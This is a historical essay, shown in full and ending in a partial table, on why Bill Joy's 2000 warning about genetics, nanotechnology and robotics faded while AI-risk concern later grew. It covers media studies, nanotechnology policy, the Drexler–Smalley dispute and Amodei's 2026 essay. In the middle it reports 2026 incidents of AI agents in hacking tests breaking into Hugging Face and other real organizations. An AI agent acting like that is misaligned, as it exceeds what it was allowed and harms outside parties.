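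These proposals are far more specific than "relinquishment", but Gates still met a reaction that Joy would have recognized. ABC News headlined its story *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription* (2026). Gates was also pessimistic about his chances. According to Gulf News' *Bill Gates warns AI could destroy jobs within a decade*, he wrote in the essay that he would probably support a plan to ease the transition if one existed, but that the economic and geopolitical incentives to move fast were too strong. In 2000, Joy had told Markoff something very similar about commercial development.

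Gates had already said in 2015 that he was worried about superintelligence, and he had signed the extinction statement in 2023. Those were easy ways to lend his name to other people's work, whereas the 2026 essay was his own project. The essay drew more attention to him personally, but it did not come with a letter that readers who agreed could sign.

By 12 September, the Afghan news agency Khaama Press had covered Gates's essay in *Bill Gates Warns AI Could Reshape the Future*. The White House commitment that followed in the autumn dealt with self-regulation by AI companies, which wasn't one of Gates's three remedies. It is too early to call his essay a one-off warning, since Joy was still giving a talk or publishing an article every week seven months after his own. Gates could also fund the follow-through through his foundation, which plans to spend $200 billion over the next two decades.

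## The case for machine progress and outside events

Bill Gates published his essay six weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Joy had no comparable event to cite in March 2000. A third view is that this difference matters more than how famous the two men were or how long anyone had worked on the problem. On this view, people worry about a technology when they can see it working, and neither a celebrity nor a small institute can make them worry before then.

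Joy's essay offers a rough test of whether technical progress mattered, because it warned the same readers about both nanotechnology and intelligent machines. Both warnings had the same famous author, and neither had an organization to carry it on afterwards. Nobody has built a self-replicating assembler, and hardly anyone now worries about gray goo. Intelligent machines improved enormously, and worry about them grew. Persistence alone can't explain the difference, because nanotechnology had a persistent group too. Eric Drexler's Foresight Institute was founded in 1986, fourteen years before the Singularity Institute.

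### From robot dolls to break-ins

In 2000 the most impressive thinking machine most people had heard of was Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion three years earlier but could only play chess. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, identified the subject keywords most characteristic of New York Times articles that mentioned AI. The keywords for 2000 to 2004 include drones, vacuum cleaners and dolls, while those for 2010 to 2015 include driverless vehicles, computer vision and "doomsday".

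In 2012 a neural network built by Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. The result astonished specialists, but few newspaper readers would have noticed it. Specialists and investors could therefore see progress sooner than the public could, which may partly explain why prominent people spoke up in 2014. The May 2014 article by Stephen Hawking and his co-authors cited self-driving cars, a computer's victory on the quiz show Jeopardy! and the voice assistants on people's phones.

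AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, years before many experts had expected it. Most people had to rely on others' accounts of what AlphaGo could do, but they could try ChatGPT themselves after OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022.

The incidents of 2026 went further, because machines had now done some of what the warnings described. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the July attack on Hugging Face. The agents were taking a hacking test at the time, so OpenAI intended them to hack, but not to attack another company. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests. These events made the employees' letter of 28 July much more newsworthy, but Anthropic's management had already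 argued in June for slowing down.

### Downs's cycle

The economist Downs (1972) proposed a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" to explain why public interest in a problem comes and goes. The blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints his account of the stages. Joy's essay went through only some of them.

In the first, "pre-problem" stage, something is badly wrong and a few experts are alarmed, but the public isn't. This roughly describes the years when only people like Drexler and Ray Kurzweil discussed runaway replicators. But Downs was writing about poverty, racism and pollution, which were already hurting people, while Joy was writing about a forecast.

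The second stage is "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". Dramatic events alarm the public, and politicians promise that the country can solve the problem fairly quickly. Joy did raise alarm, though through a magazine article rather than dramatic events. He never got the enthusiasm, because relinquishment was hardly an appealing promise for a politician to make.

Next, people gradually realize how much they would have to give up to solve the problem, and that many of them benefit from what causes it. With Joy this took a few weeks, because his critics began with what people would have to give up. In the fourth stage, people become discouraged, avoid thinking about the problem or get bored, and public attention turns to a newer issue.

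Two obvious candidates for the newer issue are the fall in technology shares and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index reached a record close on 10 March 2000, two days before the Washington Post introduced Joy's warning. It then lost more than half its value by the end of the year and 78 percent by October 2002. Engineers who feared losing their jobs had a more immediate concern than what might happen by 2030.

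But the dates don't fit this explanation very well. Joy was still campaigning in October 2000, six months after shares fell steeply, and the essay had already faded from the news by the time of the attacks. Newspaper coverage of nanotechnology, one of his subjects, kept growing throughout this period. The crash and the attacks probably made it harder to revive the warning, but that is an inference from their timing, and there is little sign that either one ended it.

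The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 may have done more to change which part of Joy's warning people remembered. They killed five Americans within weeks of the September 11 attacks, and the government began spending heavily on biodefence. Joy's later work also concentrated on disease. The letters gave the biological part of his essay a kind of evidence that the part about robots lacked.

In the fifth, "post-problem" stage, interest is low but the institutions created at the peak usually survive. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, a product of President Johnson's War on Poverty. It closed in 1975, though another agency took over its work. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organization. In policy areas that peaked in the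 1940s or 1960s, this activity was on average 66 percent greater after the peak decade than before it. Some of that increase may only reflect the growth of the federal government. Still, the finding suggests that a burst of attention can have lasting effects if somebody follows through by setting up an office before it fades.

Downs only partly supports the view that concern follows progress. He thought public alarm mostly doesn't reflect real conditions, which are often far worse before the public takes an interest. But he also limited his cycle to problems that hurt only a minority, arise from arrangements benefiting many or powerful people, and aren't, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. Joy's warning fitted fairly well by the summer of 2000, since nobody had yet suffered and there was nothing new to show on television. AI after 2022 fits badly, because it affects the work of a great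 many people and a new model comes out every few months.

### Thirty years of the New York Times

The longest useful measurement of concern comes from Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. They collected more than three million New York Times articles published between January 1986 and mid-2016 and pulled out the paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". There were over 8,000, and they paid three online workers to rate each one for relevance to AI and optimism, and to mark which hopes or concerns from a fixed list it expressed.

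One item on the list was "loss of control", meaning humans losing control of powerful AI systems. For each year, the study gives the percentage of AI articles with at least one paragraph expressing that fear. A paragraph counted if at least one worker marked it as doing so. When the researchers checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it counted were mistakes. Requiring two votes removed the mistakes but missed 41 percent of the genuine cases.

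Fear of losing control was more than three times as common in recent AI articles as in those of the 1980s. Fast and Horvitz date the growth to the later years of their series and don't mention a rise in 2000. Their data can't rule one out, because they include only 231 mentions in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. A few stories about Joy could have moved the percentage for 2000, and stories about gray goo wouldn't have counted unless they also mentioned AI or robots.

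The timing of AI coverage in general is clearer. Coverage fell after 1987, when the field's commercial boom collapsed, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It began rising steeply in late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, so most of the early growth was in optimistic articles.

That rise came three years before the image-recognition result, so the result can't explain it. Fast and Horvitz call its cause unclear, but they note a revival of neural networks and a front-page story in the Times about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California. The meeting was part of the AAAI's sceptical study of 2009, which Horvitz had helped to lead. John Markoff, who had covered Joy's essay in 2000, wrote the story and reported that the scientists were "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI. So progress may have caused the rise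 indirectly, by worrying experts whom a newspaper would then quote, though this effect is hard to separate from that of prominence.

### After 2016

The larger increase came after that study ended. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, counted Wall Street Journal articles that contain at least one word for AI and one for risk. They made up 0.31 percent of the newspaper's articles in 2016 and 7.70 percent in 2025, about twenty-five times as much. The share was low before 2016 and rose most sharply after 2022. Shen checked and found that some of the counted articles were not about the dangers of AI, so the trend is more reliable than the percentages.

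A narrower search is better evidence about the effect of fame. The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea* describes 9,380 articles from 1980 to 2023 in the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post that use the word "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" and mention nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. AI was practically absent through 2015, despite Joy's week of broadcasts in 2000 and warnings from Hawking and Elon Musk in 2014. In 2023, AI overtook nuclear war for the first time.

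The rise may have begun a little before ChatGPT. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, found more than 2,000 English-language articles since 2005 that mention both AI and "existential risk", with an upturn from around 2017. She thought advances in machine learning and growing ethical concerns had probably contributed. We can't learn much about Joy from her search, since it starts in 2005 and few journalists used the phrase in 2000.

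Public concern about AI jumped in opinion polls and then leveled off. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 37 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life in 2021, 38 percent in 2022, and 52 percent in 2023, after ChatGPT had reached a mass audience. But Hinton's resignation and the one-sentence statement on extinction also came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so we can't tell from the jump whether ChatGPT or warnings from famous people had more effect.

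The plateau is a problem for both theories. The figure was 51 percent in 2024, 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026. If concern followed capability, it should have kept climbing, because the models of 2026 were far better than those of 2023. If it followed Downs's theory, it should have started to fall. Concern did keep rising among adults under thirty. The latest survey ended about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so it doesn't show how people reacted to the break-ins.

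### Why losing control?

Better chatbots give people many things to worry about, and most of the increase has little to do with Joy's robot species. Shen matched the recurring topics in the Journal's articles to seven categories of AI risk. Privacy, misinformation, misuse, and social and environmental harm all received some weight, but safety failures in the AI systems themselves received none. The matching was automatic and worked on broad topics, so this doesn't mean the Journal ignored the subject. One article in the sample has a headline about a "Godfather of AI" who feared human extinction.

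Other studies found a similar balance. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), existential threats made up 9.0 percent of the AI risks covered in European and Middle Eastern news, the highest share of any region. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that articles in Sweden about short-term risks increased most after ChatGPT, while articles about long-term risks increased more modestly. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that language about danger grew from 1.76 to 2.19 percent of the language patterns it tracked. Journalists also referred more often to "AI risks" without saying what they were.

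Machine progress can't explain who supplied the missing details. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* attributes the talk of AI risk to two communities, the rationalists around Eliezer Yudkowsky's LessWrong and the effective altruists, and says reporters should have made this clear. Freethink meant this as criticism, but it also describes well what persistence had achieved. When journalists suddenly needed someone to explain how a machine could escape human control, those people had been writing about it for fifteen years or more.

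The names in the British press follow a similar pattern. In the articles that Nerlich read, Kurzweil disappears after 2007, while Nick Bostrom, who ran an institute at Oxford, remains. The astronomer Martin Rees became a regular source in 2012, when he, Jaan Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price set up a centre at Cambridge to study existential risk. Some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies. The centre opened before AlphaGo or ChatGPT, so its founders hadn't waited for the public to become interested.

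### Earlier predictions of doom

Some sceptics think none of this needs a special explanation, because people are always predicting that technology will destroy the world. Nathan Myhrvold made this point about Joy in 2000. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* makes the case in more detail. It covers nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and AI, and concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply."

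Palladium's history, which is more careful than Myhrvold's remark, finds no popular fear of this kind during the Industrial Revolution. Victorian intellectuals worried that Britain's coal would run out, but the public took little notice. The fear first became widespread after the First World War, when people reasoned that ever more powerful weapons would eventually destroy civilization. The fear was a reasonable response to evidence, and it led to the League of Nations and a treaty limiting warships.

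The record of failed predictions is a good reason to doubt any new one, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody would be alive to look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, and people may have prevented some disasters by acting on the warnings. Palladium itself says that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately.

Events seem to have a lot to do with which threats worry the public. The newspapers in The Conversation's study wrote most about nuclear apocalypse during the Cold War, about climate in the 2000s and 2010s, and about disease during the COVID-19 pandemic, and they wrote far more about AI after ChatGPT came out. Readers may always have an appetite for doom, but that doesn't explain the timing of these changes.

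Sceptics have a better case against the arguments themselves. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that bold claims often lacked support. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) points out that the warnings of 2025 revive ideas from Bostrom's 2014 book and from the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote about an intelligence explosion in 1965. It also repeats the charge that talk of a machine takeover distracts from the power AI companies already have.

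People extrapolated from technological trends long before Joy did so with computer chips. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend more on beliefs about history than on technical evidence. One of their examples is the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal production doubled. He later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

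Adams and Good came up with the argument without a working machine. But Adams's law never became a popular fear, and fifty years after Good published his idea, the newspapers still almost never mentioned AI when they wrote about the apocalypse.

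## Whether the essay really left nothing behind

Newspapers are only one place to look for traces of Joy's essay. The case for persistence assumes that it left almost none, but officials can start a programme because of an essay, opponents can change their behaviour, and readers can remember it for decades, all without its author's help. Many things that happened after April 2000 would have happened without the essay, so the useful evidence comes from people who named Joy or gave his warning as a reason for what they did.

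### A workshop, a law and two research centres

At first glance, Joy's essay seems to have prompted American research on the social effects of nanotechnology. In September 2000, six months after the essay appeared, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, held a two-day workshop on the subject and published the papers as a book the next year. In December 2003 President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which required the federal programme to take ethical, legal and environmental concerns into account. In 2005 the NSF began funding university centres to study those concerns.

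But officials had other reasons for wanting this research. According to Physics Today's *The larger world of nano*, they had it in mind even before they founded the National Nanotechnology Initiative. The Human Genome Project had paid for similar studies, which seemed to have prevented public suspicions, such as that it was a cover for eugenics. The initiative's promoters also believed that nanotechnology would change life so much that society would need scholars' help to prepare. Bennett and Sarewitz trace the promise of social research to the initiative's beginnings, and officials had unveiled the initiative some months before Joy's essay came out, although Physics Today's founding date of 2001 would allow the essay to have come first.

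Bennett and Sarewitz list three precedents for that promise: the genome studies, a federal programme on the human side of climate change, and the 1999 report of the information technology committee that Joy co-chaired. If Joy influenced the decision to fund this research at all, he may have done so through that little-remembered report rather than the essay.

The NSF would probably have held its workshop without Joy, but he had much more effect on what people talked about there. Several contributors used it to answer him. John Armstrong, who had run research at IBM, gave his paper the subtitle "Why the Future Needs Us", and Brown and Duguid contributed a version of their reply to Joy. Tenner (2001), in *Nanotechnology and unintended consequences*, thought "the note of alarm among the leaders of change" was new at the turn of the century, and gave Eric Drexler and Joy as examples. The chemist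 Richard Smalley wrote about the fear of nanobots.

Few of the participants wanted what Joy wanted. Bennett and Sarewitz, one of whom attended, call the event wide-ranging and ill-focused, and most participants were mainly interested in how to advance nanotechnology and its benefits. The book's editors wrote in the introduction that social research would help the country use the technology "sooner, better, and with greater confidence". A later chapter mentions "necessary course corrections", which is about as close as the book's official purpose comes to Joy's.

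The workshop in turn influenced Congress. *NSF and the Societal Dimensions of Nano-science and Technology* describes how a National Academies committee drew heavily on the workshop when reviewing the initiative in 2002, and congressional staff then quoted that review at length. In the background paper for a hearing on 9 April 2003, printed in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), the staff also summarized Joy's essay, writing that many experts had dismissed his predictions as science fiction but that the article "did energize a debate". They credited Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* with bringing Joy's concerns to a wider public.

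That is a clear official acknowledgement that the essay mattered, though only as background. The staff who drafted the act gave Bennett and Sarewitz more ordinary explanations for its contents. They required laboratories to combine social and technical research because the genome project had kept the two apart, and its social studies had no way of influencing the science. One drafter called the idea "common sense". Senate staff wanted a national research centre partly because they thought the University of South Carolina could win it, and the senior Democrat on their committee came from that state.

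The requirement for public discussions, for example through citizens' panels, can also be traced to one person, the political theorist Langdon Winner, who proposed such panels when he testified in April. In a message of 9 May, printed in the online newsletter NetFuture, he wrote that they had got into the House bill, "much to everybody's surprise". Republican staff and the Bush administration opposed the provision, but a Democratic representative obtained it in exchange for supporting the bill.

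Bennett and Sarewitz still think that the social provisions as a whole responded to the public debate that began around the time of Joy's essay. That seems reasonable, but by 2003 the debate also included Crichton's readers and the ETC Group, an activist organization that had fought genetically modified crops. Its director had published a ten-page summary of nanotechnology research in a 1999 article, before Joy's essay. Legislators had also watched the fights over nuclear waste and genetically modified food. Joy was one cause among several, and nobody has shown that the act would have been different without him.

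Fisher and Mahajan thought the act could mark "a radical shift" in science policy, because it allowed social concerns to influence research. They also pointed out, according to Bennett and Sarewitz, that most of the act was about speeding up nanotechnology. The version the House passed authorized $2.36 billion over three years. The law cited public concern about nanotechnology but funded much more nanotechnology research, while Joy had asked for less research of certain kinds.

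### How much money

Funding for social research was small at first. The NSF invited proposals in the 2001 fiscal year, but few scholars applied and none won a grant. The National Academies committee blamed how the agency had set up the competition. Social scientists had to compete with engineers, studies of social effects were one of six optional extras in a proposal, and no social scientist sat on the review committees.

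Bennett and Sarewitz estimate that the NSF spent about $10 million on social implications, broadly defined, over the programme's first four years, in grants ranging from about $30,000 to $1.7 million. It spent about $750 million on all nanotechnology research, and all federal agencies together spent about $2.7 billion. Social research received less than 0.4 percent of the federal total. The law required the genome project to spend 5 percent on such research, and the same rule would have provided $135 million for studying nanotechnology's social implications.

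Reason's *The Smaller the Better* gives a much higher figure, about $28 million for social implications out of a $774 million programme. The initiative's budget combined social implications with education and worker training, which probably explains most of the difference, so the lower estimate is the better guide to spending on the study of risks and ethics.

In August 2004 the NSF opened a competition for a Center for Nanotechnology in Society, offering about $2.6 million a year for five years, with a possible five more. In October 2005 it divided the money, giving about $6.2 million to Arizona State University, $5 million to the University of California, Santa Barbara, and smaller grants to South Carolina and Harvard. Bennett and Sarewitz worked at Arizona State, which was competing for this funding when they wrote their history of the programme, in which they complained that earlier grants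 lacked a strategy. The competition may have influenced their enthusiasm for the new kind of centre, though it doesn't affect their figures.

The two main centres received more than twice what MIRI spent between 2010 and 2014. The social effects of nanotechnology had become a lasting issue, with paid workers, regular funding and a place in federal law. But the funding competition covered different questions from Joy's: barriers to adoption, the needs of the workforce, public participation and the ethics of choosing research priorities. A scholar could spend a career on those questions without asking whether to relinquish any technology. Joy brought these institutions publicity and a topic of conversation, but other people supplied the plan and the money.

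### "You and people around you have scared our children"

Joy's effect on Drexler is easier to document, and it was mostly bad. Drexler had been publishing on molecular machines since 1981 and had warned of their dangers in *Engines of Creation* in 1986. He concluded that the United States and its allies should research the technology vigorously, because it was coming and somebody worse might get it first. Joy repeated the warning but drew the opposite conclusion, which made Drexler's scenario an embarrassment to the federal programme.

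Smalley had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering buckyballs, hollow molecules of carbon, and he was the programme's leading scientific advocate. He had once admired Drexler, and told him that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own journey in nanotechnology. But in his contribution to the NSF workshop, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*, he called self-replicating nanobots "an impossible, childish fantasy". He wrote that in "the millennial year 2000" they had become the main fear about nanotechnology, that the country should not let a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" scare it away, and that the initiative should go forward.

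Smalley gave his reasons in September 2001, in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, where he answered "never" to the question of how soon nanometre-scale robots like Drexler's would arrive. He calculated that one assembler placing a billion atoms per second would take 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 19 million years, to make a mole of material, which contains about 6 × 10²³ atoms (12 grams in the case of carbon). If the assembler could also copy itself once a second, there would be 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, assemblers after a minute, and together they could make a mole in less than a millisecond. An assembler would therefore have to replicate to be useful for making anything large enough to hold, but replication could get out of control. Smalley referred to Joy's essay when he discussed that danger.

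He then argued that the machine can't exist. To control a chemical reaction, it would have to hold every atom around the reaction site, but its manipulators would be too big to fit because they are made of atoms themselves. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. The atoms would also stick to the manipulator carrying them, which was the "sticky fingers" problem.

Drexler replied in an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) prints all four letters of their exchange, which appeared that December in Chemical & Engineering News, the magazine of the American Chemical Society. Drexler said that he had never proposed such fingers, and noted that enzymes and ribosomes in living cells assemble complicated molecules without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, and that nothing that works only in water can make steel, silicon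 or most other materials used in modern technology. He asked what chemistry Drexler had in mind that could do an enzyme's job without water.

Drexler's next letter described a desktop-sized factory in which computers, conveyors and positioning devices would bring reactive molecules together in the right place and orientation. It would have no swarm of roaming nanobots. Smalley thought this missed the point. He wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, but mostly not the one you want, and that he had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work reliably.

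Each man had a fair complaint. Drexler's proposal didn't involve fingers, so Smalley had begun by refuting something else. Smalley was entitled to ask for the chemistry, and Drexler's reference to a book of calculations didn't demonstrate it. Settling the argument required experiments that nobody was funding.

Smalley's last letter suggests that he was worried about the effect on children as well as the chemistry. He had just spoken to about 700 pupils near Houston and read the 30 best of their essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half of the 30 writers assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of those were deeply worried. He told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." *Engines of Creation* was older than most of the children, who are more likely to have picked up the idea from the publicity after 2000. Joy and Crichton had contributed far more to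 that publicity than Drexler had.

Alarm over Joy's essay may have helped cause Smalley's attack. Foresight Nanotech Institute, as Drexler's organization later called itself, claimed that Smalley dismissed the concerns because he feared for government funding after the Wired article. Foresight was his opponent, but Baum, who was not a party to the dispute, also wrote that Smalley's objections went beyond science. According to Baum, Smalley thought speculation about dangers threatened public support, and Baum's first example of it was Joy's essay. Pirtle (2006) describes other scientists, affiliated with the initiative, fighting the essay's picture of nanotechnology.

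But disbelief in Drexler's machines is older than the essay. The New York Times reviewed his book sceptically in 1986, and Scientific American published an unflattering profile of him in 1996. Smalley could also have reached his technical objections in any year. But in 2000 Joy, a famous figure, turned an eccentric idea into a reason to stop research that the government had just agreed to fund. His essay probably explains why Smalley argued so publicly, and why he began when he did, better than it explains why he disagreed.

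Drexler's loss is hard to measure in dollars. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, written after a National Research Council report of late 2006, says the government had spent no research money on his kind of nanotechnology. It hadn't been funding him before Joy's essay either, so he didn't lose a grant. But he was shut out of a boom that his own book had helped to start, in which annual federal spending rose from $270 million to $961 million in four years. He also lost the word "nanotechnology". By 2003 so many people were using it for other things that he had begun to call his goal "molecular manufacturing", although Joy was hardly to blame for that.

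Drexler told Smalley that the "dangerous illusion" of infeasibility had held back American progress. He repeatedly asked for an independent scientific review, and the 2006 report gave him a version of one. By then, the best-known scientific answer to when such machines might be built had been "never" for five years. The council found that work on them had mostly involved abstract models, and it recommended experiments to find out what was possible.

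Drexler's side gained something from the attention. Two of the four witnesses at the House hearing were Ray Kurzweil and Christine Peterson, the president of the Foresight Institute, and Congress might not have invited them if Joy and Crichton had not written. According to Edge, Robert Freitas's paper on runaway replicators had also gone to the officials responsible for the initiative. Freitas proposed ways to detect such an outbreak, including by the heat the replicators would give off, and compared their energy use with that of all the world's insects and birds. The paper was the kind of technical follow-up that Joy's essay lacked, but it led to no federal programme.

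On balance, Joy's warning harmed a less famous group that had been working on the same danger for fourteen years, which counts against the idea that prominence and persistence naturally help each other. Joy gave Drexler's scenario its largest audience, but he attached it to a proposal that Drexler rejected and that the field's leaders had strong reasons to fight. Drexler was much easier to attack because, unlike Joy, he needed chemists to take him seriously.

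### Biology without Joy

Joy thought engineered disease was the most immediate of the dangers he described, and the United States later created something a little like the limits on knowledge he wanted. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, established in 2004, advises the government on research that could help someone make a weapon. In 2011 it asked two leading journals to leave important details out of papers on making bird flu spread between mammals. It changed its mind the following year after seeing revised versions.

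The board's history can be explained without Joy. It came out of a 2003 report by a National Academies committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink, which was worried about particular experiments. Australian researchers had reported in 2001 that they had accidentally made mousepox far deadlier, and an American group had built a working poliovirus from mail-order DNA in 2002. The anthrax letters had also shown that somebody was willing to use disease as a weapon. For a biologist, any of these was better evidence than an essay by a software designer. By the time Joy and Kurzweil objected to publication of the 1918 influenza genome in 2005, the board had already reviewed and approved the papers.

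Biologists also had a tradition of restraint. In the 1970s they paused some experiments with recombinant DNA and then agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar. The physicist Freeman Dyson, reviewing *Prey* in the New York Review of Books in 2003, took Joy's biological fears seriously but complained that he had ignored this history. The history may explain why the essay left no institution behind in biology. The field already had people whose job was to think about the problem, and they were used to consulting one another.

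### The literature on extinction

Joy's influence is more likely to appear in books and papers about human extinction. Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper "Existential Risks" includes misused nanotechnology, badly programmed superintelligence and engineered disease among its dangers, which are also Joy's three subjects. But Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence since 1998, and both men relied on Drexler's book and on John Leslie's work on human extinction, so the similarity may come from their shared reading rather than from Joy's essay.

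Joy and Bostrom also reached different conclusions. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He instead suggested "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This approach doesn't require anyone to give up a whole field, and it gave later researchers something to work on. "Existential risk" became the name of a subject with its own research centres, while "relinquishment" still referred mainly to Joy's proposal.

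The astronomer Martin Rees, in his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, gave civilization no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. He especially worried that a few people, or even one, could cause a biological catastrophe, and he bet that an act of bioterror or a biological accident would kill a million people by 2020. Joy had a similar fear of what individuals could do, and Rees almost certainly knew his essay. But Rees was writing after the anthrax letters, and he had been thinking about nuclear weapons and Pugwash for much longer than Joy had. It would be a mistake to credit Joy with the book, or with the Cambridge centre Rees later helped to found.

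The clearest borrowing of vocabulary is in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which organizes a long chapter around Joy's abbreviation "GNR" and uses it again in the title of the chapter on dangers. Kurzweil had been the source of much of Joy's alarm, so he was adopting Joy's label for an idea he had helped inspire.

### What Amodei took from Joy

The 2003 nanotechnology act contains one sentence about AI, which lists the development of "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" among the social concerns that research should address. Bennett and Sarewitz traced this wording to the concerns of a single representative. The NSF then included AI among the possible topics for its new centre. In 2004, when the Singularity Institute had very little money, the NSF was therefore offering $2.6 million a year for a programme that could have included superintelligence. Hardly anyone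 in a university was ready to apply on those grounds, and the act's sentence seems to have had no effect on AI research.

Joy's most important known reader in AI, Anthropic head Dario Amodei, came much later. On 26 January 2026 he published an essay of about 20,000 words, the length that reporters had wrongly given for Joy's. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought people should read it more for its remedies than for its warnings, which nobody said about Joy's essay.

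Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* takes one of its headings, "A surprising and terrible empowerment", from the sentence in which Joy predicted what new technology would do for "extreme individuals". Directly under the heading, Amodei names Joy and his essay and quotes him at length. In a footnote he writes that he read the essay when it came out and that it had "a profound impact on me". He calls it surprisingly prescient and admires its compassion, but he says that it was too pessimistic, both then and now, and that he doesn't think relinquishing whole areas of technology is the answer.

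He took only one part of Joy's argument. He begins the section containing Joy's phrase by supposing that people have solved the problem of AI systems going out of control, then asks what malicious people might do with obedient ones. Most of the section is about biological weapons, and it leaves out Joy's robot species and his humans who depend on machines.

Amodei also corrected the part of Joy's argument that he borrowed. A mass killing, he argues, needs both a motive and the ability to carry it out, and the two seldom go together. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. He names exceptions, including Theodore Kaczynski, whose writing had so disturbed Joy, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed people with nerve gas in Tokyo but failed in its attempts at biological weapons. Powerful AI could give an angry person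 with no training the ability they lack by guiding them through the work over weeks or months and correcting their mistakes.

Joy had written that knowledge alone would be enough. Amodei's quotation leaves that sentence out, perhaps only to save space, but his argument depends on the claim having been wrong in 2000. The genomes of dangerous viruses have been freely available for years, and Amodei thinks a lack of practical skill has kept most people from using them. On this account, Joy was right about individuals but too early about the means, because he expected biology to become easy by itself. This revision also answers the objection that twenty-five years passed without the disaster Joy described.

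Amodei's remedies are much closer to Kurzweil's than to Joy's. He wants filters that stop AI models from helping with biological weapons, laws that make companies disclose what they find, and limits on the export of advanced chips. In January he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. By July he had signed the employees' letter asking for the means to control its pace. He didn't credit Joy with that change, and the events between January and July explain it better than Joy's essay does.

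The footnote is good evidence that the essay reached someone who later became influential, since Amodei had little reason to make up the influence of a magazine article that most of his readers had forgotten. It is weaker evidence that Joy changed what Amodei did. Amodei was a teenager in 2000, and he was recalling the essay's "profound impact" on him a quarter of a century later. He doesn't write that it led him to work on AI or to start a company concerned with AI safety. He had also encountered the Singularity Institute's arguments by 2011, years before he was in a position to act on anyone's.

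## Comparing warnings with and without organizations

Amodei remembered Joy's essay, but a history of AI risk can easily leave it out. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) lists the main events in the spread of the idea from 1863 to August 2015, and its only entry for 2000 is the founding of the Singularity Institute. Someone compiling the same list in 2003 would probably have included Joy and had little reason to mention the institute, which was then a charity with hardly any staff.

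The institute appears in such lists because its issue succeeded, so comparing it only with Joy may overstate the value of persistence. A fairer comparison includes obscure groups that persisted and failed, and famous people who persisted. The table sorts thirteen warnings by whether the people behind them were prominent at the time and whether they worked on the issue for at least five years.

| Kind | Case | Date and warning | Follow-through | Staff and money | Outcome |
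|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent, brief | Bill Joy | 2000: GNR could end the species | About 3 years of talks and drafts | None | Faded |
| Prominent, brief | Stephen Hawking | 2001: computers could take over | None until 2014 | None | A few days of news |
| Prominent, brief | Paul Berg and other biologists | 1974: combining DNA could create dangerous organisms | 2 years | Borrowed from scientific bodies | Lasting issue |
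| Prominent, sustained | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | 1945: nuclear war | About 80 years | Paid staff, donations | Lasting issue |
| Prominent, sustained | Pugwash meetings | 1957: nuclear war | Nearly 70 years | Small staff, a rich patron at first | Lasting issue |
| Prominent, sustained | Martin Rees | 2003: civilization may not survive the century | Over 20 years | A university centre, proposed in 2012 | Lasting issue |
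| Prominent, sustained | Kevin Warwick | 1995: machines could take over | At least 5 years | A university department that built robots | Publicity |
| Obscure, sustained | Foresight Institute | 1986: runaway assemblers | 40 years | No employees in 2013; $3.7 million spent in 2024 | Issue faded, group grew |
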